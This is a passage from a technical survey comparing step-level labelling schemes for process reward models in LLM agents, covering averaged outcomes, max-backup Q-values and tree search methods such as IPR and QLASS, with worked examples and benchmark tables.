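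*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the amount of sampling by using a binary search to find the first error. If some continuations from the middle of a solution succeed, the error must lie in the second half; if none do, it lies in the first. For 15 steps, this takes about 4 rounds of sampling instead of 14. But the search finds only the point where continuations stop succeeding and gives no values for most of the other steps. Agents need those values because their chance of success can fall and recover several times in an episode.

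### Success fractions and hard labels

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced sampled continuations as a replacement for human step labels in mathematics. A model called the completer finishes a partial solution $N$ times, and a program checks the final answers. If $K$ of them are correct, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{K}{N}, \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } K \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } K = 0 \end{cases}$$

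The soft label is the averaged-outcome label for a binary reward. The hard label is the maximum of the $N$ rewards, and *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) writes it that way. Its expected value is $1 - (1-p)^N$, so it depends on the number of continuations as well as on the step:

| Chance of success $p$ | Soft label, expected | Hard label, expected, $N = 4$ | Hard label, expected, $N = 16$ |
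|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

More continuations make the soft label more precise without shifting its expected value, but they push the hard label towards 1 for every step from which the policy can succeed at all. With 16 continuations, the hard label is almost always 1 whether the chance of success is 25% or 50%. Xi and colleagues used the hard label, with 16 continuations per step, as the sampling baseline for their bootstrapped labels, so their comparison does not test averaging.

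*Math-Shepherd* found the same effect when it compared its labels with human labels. The hard label matched the human label 86% of the time at $N = 4$, but less often at larger $N$, as more continuations reached the right answer from faulty steps. The soft label kept improving as $N$ grew.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained three PRMs, each on labels from a different source. The first two used the same 860,000 solutions, but one learned from labels based on continuations and the other from the labels of a large language model that judged each step. The third used 264,000 samples with human labels. The table gives each PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench and its accuracy in picking one of eight solutions.

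| Source of labels | Finding errors (F1) | Choosing among eight solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 40.1 | 65.9 |
| Language model as judge | 46.5 | 65.3 |
| Human annotators | 56.5 | 64.9 |

Continuation labels were clearly the worst for finding errors and slightly the best for choosing solutions, though a majority vote over the eight answers did better, at 66.2%. This pattern is consistent with labels that estimate future success rather than correctness. Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction, which explains why a PRM trained on continuation labels chose solutions best when they used only its score for the last step. Multiplying the scores of all steps makes sense when each score is a separate judgement of correctness, but not when the scores are successive estimates of the same final outcome.

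They also compared hard and soft labels from eight continuations. At first, both reached an F1 score of 40.2. After they discarded solutions where the language-model judge placed the error at a different step, hard labels did much better than soft ones. They argue that a correct step should score 1, so a success fraction of 0.6 adds noise. For an agent, the fraction is useful. Both shoes in the shop example can lead to a perfect purchase, and only the average shows that opening the leather pair usually doesn't.

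### Iterative step-level process refinement

In *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement*, Xiong, Song and colleagues (2024) used averaged outcomes to label agents' steps. Their method, **IPR**, uses these labels to find the steps where an agent goes wrong, then trains the agent on those steps.

IPR begins with SFT on expert trajectories. A frozen copy of the resulting agent serves as the scorer: it finishes the episode five times from each step that needs a label, and the mean final reward becomes the step reward $r_s$. Each round then works as follows:

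1. Take an expert trajectory and keep the steps before step $t$.
2. Let the current agent choose its own action $\hat{a}_t$ there and play to the end.
3. Estimate the step rewards of the expert's action $a_t$ and the agent's action $\hat{a}_t$.
4. Record a mistake if the expert's step reward is higher by more than a threshold $\tau$ and the expert's final reward is also higher.
5. Pair the rest of the expert's trajectory, $e^w_{t:n}$, with the rest of the agent's, $e^l_{t:m}$.
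6. Train the agent on these pairs and use the updated agent in the next round.

In the paper's formula for $r_s$, the scorer also chooses the action at step $t$, which would give $a_t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ the same expected reward. Comparing the two works only if sampling starts after the action at step $t$. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which reuses the procedure for interpretability research, samples this way.

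In ALFWorld, $\tau$ is 0.5. With five binary outcomes, the expert's action must lead to at least three more successes than the agent's. In WebShop, $\tau$ is only 0.01, far below the sampling error. The label for opening the leather pair, for example, would have a standard error of 0.13. Many WebShop pairs could therefore pass this test by chance, so much of the filtering would depend on the comparison of final rewards.

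The agent trains on the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{outcome-DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{step-DPO}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The outcome-DPO loss compares whole trajectories, as ETO does. The step-DPO loss compares the two endings after the shared history $e_{t-1}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^w_{t:n} \mid e_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^w_{t:n} \mid e_{t-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(e^l_{t:m} \mid e_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^l_{t:m} \mid e_{t-1})}\right)\right]$$

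DPO controls only the difference between the likelihoods of the better and worse trajectories, so both can fall. The SFT loss counteracts this by raising the likelihood of the better trajectory. The step rewards determine which pairs enter the training set but don't appear in any of the losses, so once a pair is included, a large mistake counts no more than a small one.

The table shows average reward multiplied by 100 for agents built on Llama-2-7B. In InterCodeSQL, the agent queries a database to answer a question, and the reward measures the overlap between its output and the correct output. Step-PPO is PPO with the step rewards instead of the outcome reward.

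| Training | WebShop | InterCodeSQL | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.2 | 54.9 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 52.4 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Step-PPO | 64.0 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 69.4 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 57.2 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| IPR | 71.3 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 74.7 |

IPR scored highest in every column. It beat ETO by 1.7 to 4.1 points, which the paper reports as relative gains of 2.5% to 7.2%. On unseen ALFWorld tasks, the lead is about three tasks out of 134. The most striking difference is in ALFWorld, where step rewards kept PPO from collapsing as it did with a single binary reward. The PPO and ETO scores for WebShop and unseen ALFWorld match those of Song and colleagues exactly, so they probably come from the earlier runs.

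The IPR and ETO scores also come from each method's best round. In WebShop, IPR scored 68.2 after three rounds, 71.3 after four and 68.1 after five, so it led ETO by less than one point after three and five rounds. Xiong and colleagues attribute the drop after the fourth round to overfitting. They report that IPR took 5.3 hours to train, compared with 2.5 for ETO, but the 5.3 hours cover only three rounds, one fewer than IPR needed for its best WebShop score.

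The ablations suggest that the step pairs account for most of the gain. The WebShop score fell from 71.3 to 66.4, slightly below ETO, without the step-DPO loss, but only to 70.2 without the outcome-DPO loss. Removing the SFT loss had the largest effect, cutting the InterCodeSQL score from 61.3 to 31.7.

To test the step rewards directly, Xiong and colleagues compared them with a set of rules that scores each WebShop page by how close it is to the requested product. The sampled rewards agreed with the rules on which of two actions was better in up to 82% of cases. A stronger scorer agreed more often, and using more than five continuations brought little improvement. But the test included only pairs whose step rewards differed by more than 0.35. The threshold in training was only 0.01, so the labels the agent learned from were probably less accurate.

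IPR samples continuations for every new agent and doesn't need a PRM. In a separate experiment, the team trained a PRM on 70,000 labelled WebShop actions from two Llama-2 models and used its predictions instead of sampling. The table compares the resulting WebShop scores.

| Source of step rewards | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ETO) | 67.4 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| PRM predictions | 68.9 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
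| Sampled continuations | 71.3 | 72.2 | 72.0 |

The PRM kept between 38% and 76% of the gain from sampling. It worked best for Llama-3-8B, although its training data contained none of that model's actions.

These are early results from small 2023 and 2024 models, on tasks where expert trajectories have at most 20 turns. IPR also needs an expert trajectory for every training task, since the agent explores only from the expert's states. Among later methods, Choudhury avoids restoring states by averaging over full episodes that happen to repeat a state and action, and Xi and colleagues replace most of the sampling with a model's own value estimates. *TSR* (2026) uses continuations earlier, while the agent collects its training data. It scores partial trajectories by their sampled endings and continues only the most promising ones. With a 3-billion-parameter model, this beat picking the best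 of several complete attempts by 8.1 and 9.6 percentage points in two comparisons, but it required extra sampling.

### Returning to an earlier state

In a predictable simulator, replaying recorded actions restores any state. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, did this for agents that repair faults in an emulated computer network. For each continuation, they rebuilt the network, injected the same faults, replayed the agent's commands and let the agent continue for up to ten turns in total. They ran 618 continuations per GPU-hour from late turns but only 17.8 from the first three turns. Running four continuations to label each of the 28,630 turns they analysed would have taken about 6,000 GPU-hours.

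Replay fails if the same action can have different effects, and it is slow with large programs. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes agents that use chip-design tools and debuggers, where relaunching a tool from scratch limits how many alternatives an agent can try.

Snapshots avoid the replay. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the file system after every turn of a software-engineering agent and starts each branch in a fresh virtual machine. It forbids background processes, so everything the next turn needs is on disk. *DeltaBox* (2026) also saves running processes. It takes snapshots while the agent waits for the model's next response, and it rolls back within milliseconds. It can start many copies from one point in the middle of a trajectory, as an averaged label requires. *Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots to remote services that lack a snapshot function.

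These systems reduce the work of restoring a state, but the model must still generate every turn of every continuation. Restoring a snapshot also can't unsend an email that somebody has read or undo a purchase in a real shop. For computer-use agents, *PRO-CUA* (2026) samples several candidate actions in a recorded state without executing them. A PRM uses the task, the earlier actions and a screenshot to estimate whether each candidate would help. This saves the work of running the candidates in a live browser, but it replaces measured outcomes with a model's estimates.

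### The policy that finishes the episode

An averaged-outcome label depends on both the step and the policy that completes the episode. Opening the leather pair has a value of 0.4 for the shopping agent, which goes back in only 20% of cases. If training raises that share to 80%, the step's value rises to 0.85. IPR's scorer stays fixed, so its labels in the fourth round still reflect what the original SFT agent would have done.

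A stronger completer doesn't always give better labels. It can succeed from a poor position where the trained agent would always fail, and the label then overstates the step's value to that agent. *Math-Shepherd* and Xiong and colleagues both got more accurate labels from stronger models, but they judged accuracy by human labels and page scores rather than by the trained agent's own chance of success.

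Another problem is that a weak completer can have the same success rate before and after a step, even when the step helped or did harm. Labarta and colleagues could measure this because their simulator reveals how many repairs a network still needs. They took 102 commands by Qwen3-14B, of which 83 brought the network closer to repair and 19 damaged it further. For each command, they sampled four continuations from the state before it and four from the state after it, then took the difference between the two success rates. The difference was zero for 75 commands, including all 19 harmful ones. Its sign was right for 26 of the other 27.

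The outcome was mostly settled before these commands. From 85 of the 102 starting states, none of the four continuations repaired the network, and from another 16 all of them did. Breaking one more link makes no difference to an agent that was going to fail anyway, so a zero can be a correct estimate of the policy's advantage. Four continuations are also too few to detect a small chance of repair. If the chance is 10%, all four fail about two-thirds of the time. In either case, a PRM trained on these labels would not learn which commands did damage.

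## Backing up the best continuation as a Q-value

An averaged-outcome label counts every continuation from a step, good or bad. *QLASS*, released in February 2025, keeps only the best one. The method grows a tree of attempts at each training task, then labels each step with the best final reward found below it, discounted for the steps in between. If continuation $i$ from a step ends with reward $R_i$ after $k_i$ more steps, the max-backup Q label is

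$$\hat{Q}_{\max}(s_t,a_t) = \max_i \; \gamma^{\,k_i} R_i$$

A PRM learns to predict these labels and then helps the agent choose its actions.

### From expert trajectories to a value model

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fine-tune the agent on expert trajectories (also called behaviour cloning).
2. Let the agent grow an exploration tree for each training task. Then add the expert trajectory as another branch and explore from its steps too.
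3. Compute the labels from the ends of the branches back to the root.
4. Rescale the labels in each tree to run from 0 to 1.
5. Train the PRM, called QNet, to predict the rescaled labels.
6. When the agent faces a new task, sample two candidate actions at each step and execute the one that QNet scores higher.

The root of a tree is the task description, and each node below it is one action together with the history before it. To expand a node, the agent continues from that point to the end of the episode, which adds a new branch. To limit computation, the agent expands only the early part of an episode, down to depth 3 in WebShop, 6 in ScienceWorld and 8 in ALFWorld. It also doesn't explore further from the steps on a new branch that ends with a reward of zero. The expert's branch usually gives the tree at least one good ending, even for a task that the agent always fails.

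The labels come from a recursion with a discount factor of 0.9:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r_t + 0.9 \max_{a_{t+1} \in C_t} Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of next actions in the tree. The last step of a branch keeps its own reward, and $r_t$ is zero at every other step. The paper's next sentence mentions an expectation over the policy's actions, but the formula and the pseudocode both take a maximum. An expectation would give the policy's Q-value, which is a different label.

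Suppose the tree for the sneaker task contains three branches from the results page. The agent opens the leather pair and buys it (0.25), opens the leather pair but goes back and makes a perfect purchase (1), or opens the rubber pair and buys it without selecting the colour (0.75).

| Step | Best ending in the tree | Label | Rescaled label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the leather pair | Perfect purchase, five steps later | 0.59 | 0.45 |
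| Go back from the leather pair | Perfect purchase, four steps later | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Buy the leather pair | This purchase | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Open the rubber pair | Purchase without the colour, one step later | 0.68 | 0.57 |

The label for the rubber pair is below the optimal 0.81 because no branch opens that page directly and then selects the colour. The detour through the leather pair takes seven steps in total, but QLASS allows only five in WebShop, so an agent there could not recover from this mistake.

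The rescaling subtracts the lowest value in the tree and divides by the range:

$$\tilde{Q} = \frac{Q - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

This preserves the order of the steps within a task but removes the original scale. If the best branch of a hard task earns a reward of only 0.5, its last step still gets a label of 1. QNet's scores therefore don't predict the reward and can't be compared across tasks, but they can still be used to rank two actions in the same state.

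QNet starts as a copy of the fine-tuned agent, with a small network on top that outputs a number. Training minimises the squared error between this number and the label. Much of the variation in the labels reflects how close a step is to the end. In a ten-step success, the unscaled label is 0.39 for the first step and 1 for the last. One wasted step at the start lowers the first label only from 0.39 to 0.35. QNet must capture such small differences, because it is used only to choose between actions at the same point in an episode.

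In the lettuce task, the fine-tuned agent kept opening and closing the fridge. At a decisive step, QNet gave closing the fridge a score of only 0.10 and scored cooling the lettuce very highly.

### What the maximum estimates

In a predictable environment, every branch is a route that an agent could take again. The best branch can't earn more than the best possible policy would. If the policy samples a fixed number of continuations, the best of them is also, on average, at least as good as a single one. The expected label therefore lies between two Q-values:

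$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{Q}_{\max}(s,a)\big] \;\le\; Q^{*}(s,a)$$

The label is the best return found so far. It approaches the optimal Q-value as the tree grows, but equals it only if the tree contains an optimal continuation. Below the expansion depth, each step has just one continuation, so its label is that branch's final reward, discounted. In ScienceWorld, where expansion stops at depth 6, more than half of the steps in a typical episode are labeled this way.

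The maximum is an upwardly biased estimate of the policy's own Q-value, like the hard label in mathematics. If each continuation has a 25% chance of success and there is no discounting, the maximum's expected value is 0.25 with one continuation, 0.68 with four and 0.99 with 16.

The bias can also distort comparisons between steps, because a tree doesn't give every step the same number of continuations. An action that succeeds 25% of the time has an expected label of 0.99 after 16 attempts, while one that succeeds 50% of the time has an expected label of 0.50 after one attempt.

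*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the underlying problem maximisation bias. For any set of random quantities $X_a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a X_a\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[X_a\big]$$

In its example, an agent can end the episode with a reward of 0 or enter a state with many possible actions, whose rewards follow a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. Entering that state is a mistake on average. But if the agent tries ten of the actions once each, the highest reward it sees will average about 1.4, so entering the state will usually seem better than ending the episode.

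If an environment is random in this way, the label can exceed even the optimal Q-value. Suppose a shop has a product in stock a quarter of the time, whatever the agent does. The optimal Q-value of trying to buy it is 0.25, but a label taken from the best of four attempts averages 0.68. In a predictable environment, a lucky continuation at least shows that a good route exists.

The rule about zero-reward branches changes the calculation for binary rewards. In an ALFWorld tree, if the branch that first produces a step fails, the step gets a label of 0 and no further attempts. If the branch succeeds, the step already has the highest undiscounted label, and more attempts can only find a shorter route. So without discounting, a step's label would equal the reward of the branch that first produced it, unless a later branch repeated the same action. The label's expected value would be the policy's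 Q-value, as with a copied label.

So the pseudocode largely removes the upward bias in ALFWorld but leaves a lot of noise. For example, a step with a 25% chance of success gets a label of 0 three times out of four. The tree still has advantages over separate episodes, because it provides several actions from the same state and the discount favours short routes. The upward bias matters more in WebShop, where an imperfect purchase usually earns partial credit and exploration continues. The size of the bias there is unclear, since the hyperparameter list gives the tree depth but not the maximum number of branches per node.

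Other tree-search methods face the same choice between averages and maxima. Averages tend to underestimate a position's value and maxima to overestimate it, according to *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022). Programs usually average when they have few simulations and prefer the maximum when they have many. The paper proposes a compromise, the power mean, which for $N$ equally weighted continuations is

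$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

This is the ordinary average at $p = 1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. For the five leather-pair continuations, with rewards of 0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, it gives 0.40 at $p = 1$ and 0.67 at $p = 4$.

### When optimism helps

An agent with a PRM doesn't act like the policy that produced the continuations, because it can reject poor actions. On the leather pair's page, the original agent goes back in only 20% of cases. If it samples two actions and a perfect PRM chooses between them, it goes back whenever at least one of the two is "back". The chance of that is

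$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

The expected undiscounted reward rises from 0.40 to 0.52. With five candidates, the agent goes back 67% of the time and its expected reward is 0.75. This lies between the policy's own Q-value, 0.40, and the value of the best continuation, 1. More candidates and a better PRM bring the agent's expected reward closer to 1.

The gap widens if success requires several unlikely choices. Suppose an agent must make five correct choices in a row, each with a probability of 20%. It succeeds in 0.03% of attempts on its own, and in 0.6% with a perfect PRM choosing between two candidates at each step. Yet a single success in the tree gives the first of those steps a high label. The expert trajectory can have this effect on any task, since it may contain actions that the agent would almost never propose.

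Research on mathematical reasoning offers some support for optimistic labels. Zhang and colleagues tested how many of eight continuations should succeed before a step counts as correct. Their PRMs got worse as they raised the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8, and counting any success worked best. A correct step can have a low success rate because the rest of the problem is hard. With the maximum, the policy's later mistakes don't lower the step's label as long as one continuation succeeds.

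Backing up the best continuation can also give a high value to a step that is itself wrong. *GenPRM* (2025) found many incorrect steps from which some continuation still reached the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* used a language model to identify continuations that succeeded by correcting the step in question, and recounted them as failures. For continuations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised the F1 score against human labels from 0.52 to 0.69.

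The same correction would harm many agents. Going back from the leather pair is a legitimate way to finish the task, and the discount already lowers the value for the extra steps. However, the maximum doesn't account for how likely the recovery is.

### Results with Llama-2

In its experiments, QLASS uses Llama-2-7B-Chat as both the agent and the basis for QNet. The table shows average reward multiplied by 100. Best-of-6 makes six complete attempts and keeps the one with the highest true reward.

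| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Best-of-6 | 67.9 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| QLASS | 70.3 | 75.3 | 66.4 | 77.9 | 82.8 |

QLASS scored highest in every column. Its lead was large only in ALFWorld, where it solved about 111 of the 134 unseen tasks, compared with 97 for ETO. In WebShop and ScienceWorld, it beat ETO by 1.4 to 2.9 points on test sets of about 200 tasks. With Llama-2-13B, it led ETO in ScienceWorld by 1.3 points on seen tasks and 0.7 on unseen ones.

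The comparison with ETO is unequal. In the pseudocode for guided generation, the agent makes $N$ complete attempts and keeps the one with the highest true reward. The paper sets $N$ to 1 for producing self-training data but doesn't give the value for the main results. It states that all inference-time methods had the same search budget. Since QLASS samples two candidates per step, a budget of six ordinary attempts would allow about three guided ones. If the team used the budget this way, the QLASS scores come from attempts selected by true reward, which a real shopping agent would not have. SFT and ETO had one attempt each.

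Best-of-6 has the same advantage, so its gain over SFT gives a rough estimate of how much such a choice helps. In WebShop, it gains 4.8 points, compared with 7.2 for QLASS. In ALFWorld, it gains only about two points, compared with 15.6 to 17.9 for QLASS. The small gain in ALFWorld is surprising, because if each attempt had an independent 67% chance of success, six attempts would almost never all fail. Either the agent's attempts at the same task must nearly always end the same way, or random sampling must make single attempts much worse. In either case, choosing step by step found solutions that repeated complete attempts missed.

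QLASS also needed less computation during the search. In WebShop, it reached 70.3 with about 240,000 generated tokens, while Best-of-N peaked at 68.4 with 400,000. These token counts exclude the computation used to build the trees and train QNet. The full WebShop pipeline took one or two days on four or eight A6000 GPUs, and ALFWorld and ScienceWorld took four or five days.

The WebShop results also depended on a second model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which paraphrased the task description because the agent's candidate actions were too similar. Sampling more candidates helps little if they are all the same action, however good the PRM is. The other search methods in WebShop used the same paraphrasing.

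A further test cut the expert trajectories in WebShop from 1,938 to 1,000 but still let the agents explore all 1,938 tasks. The SFT score fell to 21.7 and Best-of-N to 47.1, while QLASS scored 67.3. ETO scored nearly as high, at 66.7, and lost only 0.7 points from its original score, compared with 3.0 for QLASS. Exploration can evidently replace many expert demonstrations, but this test doesn't show that doing so requires max-backup labels.

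IPR, which does no search at test time, scored one point higher than QLASS on WebShop but about eight points lower on ALFWorld. The two methods also train their agents differently, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the label. QLASS compares labels directly in a self-training experiment, where the max-backup label outperformed averaged and copied labels.

QLASS's absolute scores are low by current standards. *TAPO* (2026) reports a WebShop score of 81.2 after reinforcement learning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its set-up differs from QLASS's, but newer base models leave less room for gains like those QLASS achieved with Llama-2.

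### Averaged search values and preference training

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, also built a tree and trained a model to choose among an agent's candidate actions. Their tree stores averages, and their model learns from preferences between actions. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four operations:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, move to the child with the highest value of $V(s) + \sqrt{\eta \ln N(\text{parent}) / N(s)}$, where $N$ counts visits and $\eta = 2$. The second term favours states that the search has rarely visited.
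2. **Expansion.** Sample five possible actions at the end of the selected path.
3. **Evaluation.** Let the agent play on to the end of the episode. If it reaches the maximum depth without finishing, assign a fixed negative reward.
4. **Backup.** Add the reward $r$ to the running average of every state on the path:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \frac{V(s)\,(N(s)-1) + r}{N(s)}$$

The estimated Q-value of an action is the average value of the state it leads to. This is not quite the policy's Q-value, because the search visits promising states more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The search runs for up to 30 rounds per task but stops as soon as it finds a reward of 1.

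Methods differ in how they back up rewards. A survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), lists Agent-R and ReST-MCTS* among those that average rewards, and PG-TD and RethinkMCTS among those that take the maximum. MCTSr takes the midpoint between a node's current value and that of its best child.

Zhai and colleagues find the branch with the highest reward and turn each step on it into a preference pair. Here too, the best continuation determines the preferred action, which is the one on that branch. The rejected action is the alternative with the lowest average value in the same state. They use the averages only to choose the rejected action and don't train the model to predict them. The model is trained on these pairs of single actions with the DPO loss.

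The score of a candidate is its log-likelihood ratio, as in an implicit PRM. (The paper's scoring formula puts the preferred action in one term and the rejected action in the other, which must be a mistake, since the model scores one candidate at a time.) The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two actions in the same state, so it trains the model to rank them but not to predict how much reward to expect. As in IPR, the size of the difference in value has no effect once a pair is in the training set.

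The trained model is Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters, and Phi-3-mini produced all the training data. The agent stays unchanged. At each step, it samples five candidate actions and executes the one with the highest score. It makes a single attempt and has no access to the true reward. The table shows the average reward in WebShop and HotPotQA, where the agent searches Wikipedia to answer questions.

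| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, guided | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

The guided Phi-3-mini scored 0.61 in WebShop and 0.35 in HotPotQA. ETO, the best fine-tuning method in the comparison, scored 0.53 and 0.27, and choosing the best of five complete attempts by true reward scored 0.50 and 0.34. Each test set had 100 tasks, so the guided agent's lead over best-of-five in HotPotQA amounts to a single question. The improvements for the other agents suggest that a weak agent's exploration can produce useful rankings for a stronger one, even though the two would finish an episode differently.

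An ablation supports the use of step-level pairs. With the same DPO method but pairs of whole trajectories, the guided Phi-3-mini scored lower in WebShop at every number of candidates above one:

| Candidates per step | Trajectory pairs | Step pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first five candidates. The method also needs little training data. On HotPotQA, fewer than 400 pairs from about 250 questions produced a clear improvement.

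On new pairs from the same agent, the model ranked the right action higher 83% of the time in WebShop and 67% in HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to HotPotQA's binary reward and to the rule that ends the search at the first success. By then the other branches have had few attempts, so a rejected action might have succeeded on the next try.

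## The three labels compared, on one example and in self-training

The labelling schemes can disagree about the same pair of actions. Suppose an agent can take action A or B, and developers sample four continuations after each. The continuations after A end with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while those after B all end with 0.6. This could happen in ScienceWorld because it has long episodes and partial scores. A might start the full experiment, which the agent usually fails, while B might complete some subgoals, after which the agent makes no further progress.

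### One choice, three labels

Without discounting, the labels are:

| Label | Action A | Action B | Preferred action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-backup Q | 1 | 0.6 | A |
| Averaged outcome | 0.25 | 0.6 | B |
| Propagated outcome | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | B, after training |

The propagated labels for A scatter around 0.25. A PRM that minimises squared error predicts their mean, so it learns the same ranking as a PRM trained on averages.

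The labels still give different rankings of A and B with more sampling. Suppose A's true success rate is 25% and B always scores 0.6. The table shows how often A ranks above B under each label.

| Continuations per action | Averaging prefers A | Max backup prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 5% | 68% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 99% |

All three labels are equal when there is only one continuation. As more are added, averaging converges on B and max backup on A, because the two methods estimate different quantities.

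Discounting can reverse the max-backup ranking. Suppose the successful continuation takes six further steps after A, while each continuation after B takes only one. With a discount factor of 0.9,

$$\hat{Q}_{\max}(A) = 0.9^6 \times 1 \approx 0.531, \qquad \hat{Q}_{\max}(B) = 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$$

so B comes out slightly ahead. The discounted averages are 0.133 and 0.54, which leaves their order unchanged.

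This reversal depends on small details. Max backup ranks A higher again if the discount factor is 0.91, or if the success takes five further steps instead of six, since $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A trained PRM could also easily miss a difference of 0.009, and its choice between the two actions would then be close to random.

Discounting also doesn't make the maximum reflect reliability. A's label would be 0.531 whether one of its four continuations succeeded after six steps or all four did. B gets the higher label here because it is quicker, although its real advantage for this agent is that it never fails.

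### Which ranking an agent needs

If the agent chooses once between A and B and then carries on as before, B is better, with an expected reward of 0.6 compared with 0.25 for A. Averaged and propagated labels estimate this expected reward.

The answer changes if the agent can try several times and a checker keeps the best result. After $n$ attempts from A, the expected best reward is

$$1 - 0.75^n$$

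The expected best reward from A is 0.58 over three attempts and 0.68 over four. B gives 0.6 however often the agent repeats it, so A is better with four or more attempts. If RFT keeps only perfect runs, A is the only useful action, because one in four attempts at A adds a trajectory to the training set and B never adds any.

An agent with a PRM falls between these cases. It makes one attempt but chooses among several candidate actions at each step. Suppose success after A requires $k$ correct choices, each with probability $p$, and one wrong choice ruins the attempt. If the agent samples two candidates per step and the PRM always recognises a correct one, the chance of success is

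$$\left(1 - (1-p)^2\right)^k$$

In every row of the next table, the agent alone succeeds 25% of the time.

| Choices the agent must get right | Chance of each correct choice | Success with a perfect PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 44% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 64% |
| 6 | 79% | 77% |

If the PRM can't improve on 0.6 after B, A is better than B when the risk is spread over three or more choices. A is worse when success depends on one unlikely action, because two candidates will usually both miss it. In all four rows, the max-backup label is 1 and the averaged label is 0.25 in expectation, so neither reflects this difference. With a less accurate PRM, the risk would have to be spread over more choices for A to be better.

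If chance in the environment decides the outcome, better choices can't help, and A remains worth 0.25. *OPTS-TTPO* (Lu, Weng et al., 2026) builds this distinction into a method that grows trees of attempts during reinforcement learning. The method backs up the value of the best branch in predictable environments and the average across branches in random ones, where taking the maximum would overvalue a step because one branch got lucky.

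They also derive what the maximum adds to a policy update. At each branch point, the addition depends on the gap between the best and the average advantage $\hat{A}_c$ of the branches $c$:

$$b = \max_c \hat{A}_c - \operatorname{mean}_c \hat{A}_c$$

In the undiscounted example, the gap is 0.75 after A and zero after B. Each action leading to the branch point receives extra credit in proportion to the gap, and earlier actions receive less. The steps that led to A's one success therefore become more likely before the agent can repeat that success reliably, but the extra credit also biases the policy gradient.

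Across four Qwen3 models, the full method raised the average score over 32 attempts by 0.72 to 2.32 percentage points compared with PPO. It differs from PPO in both how it collects data and how it backs up rewards, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of the maximum alone.

*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, in mathematics. It trains a model to propose concepts that help a second model solve a problem. One version gives a series of concepts a reward of 1 if any of them leads to a correct answer. The other uses the success rate as the reward, which distinguishes consistent success from one lucky answer.

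The version trained on success rates learned faster than the version trained on the maximum. It was ahead after 200 training steps, when its proposals led to at least one correct answer in 128 attempts on 38.6% of the hard test problems. Both versions later plateaued at a similar level. Around step 750, the success-rate version fell sharply to about 28% and only partly recovered. The other version remained stable until its run ended at step 750.

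The test counts a problem as solved if any of 128 attempts is right. This suits the maximum better than a single-attempt test would, so the averaged reward's early lead is notable. The late collapse is harder to interpret because either an unstable training run or the choice of reward could have caused it.

### The self-training experiment

*QLASS* compares all three labels on LLM agents. The experiment works as follows:

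1. A fine-tuned Llama-2-7B agent explores the training tasks and builds a tree for each.
2. The team labels the steps of these trees in three ways, using the max-backup Q-value, the average of the final rewards and the propagated final reward.
3. They train a separate PRM on each set of labels.
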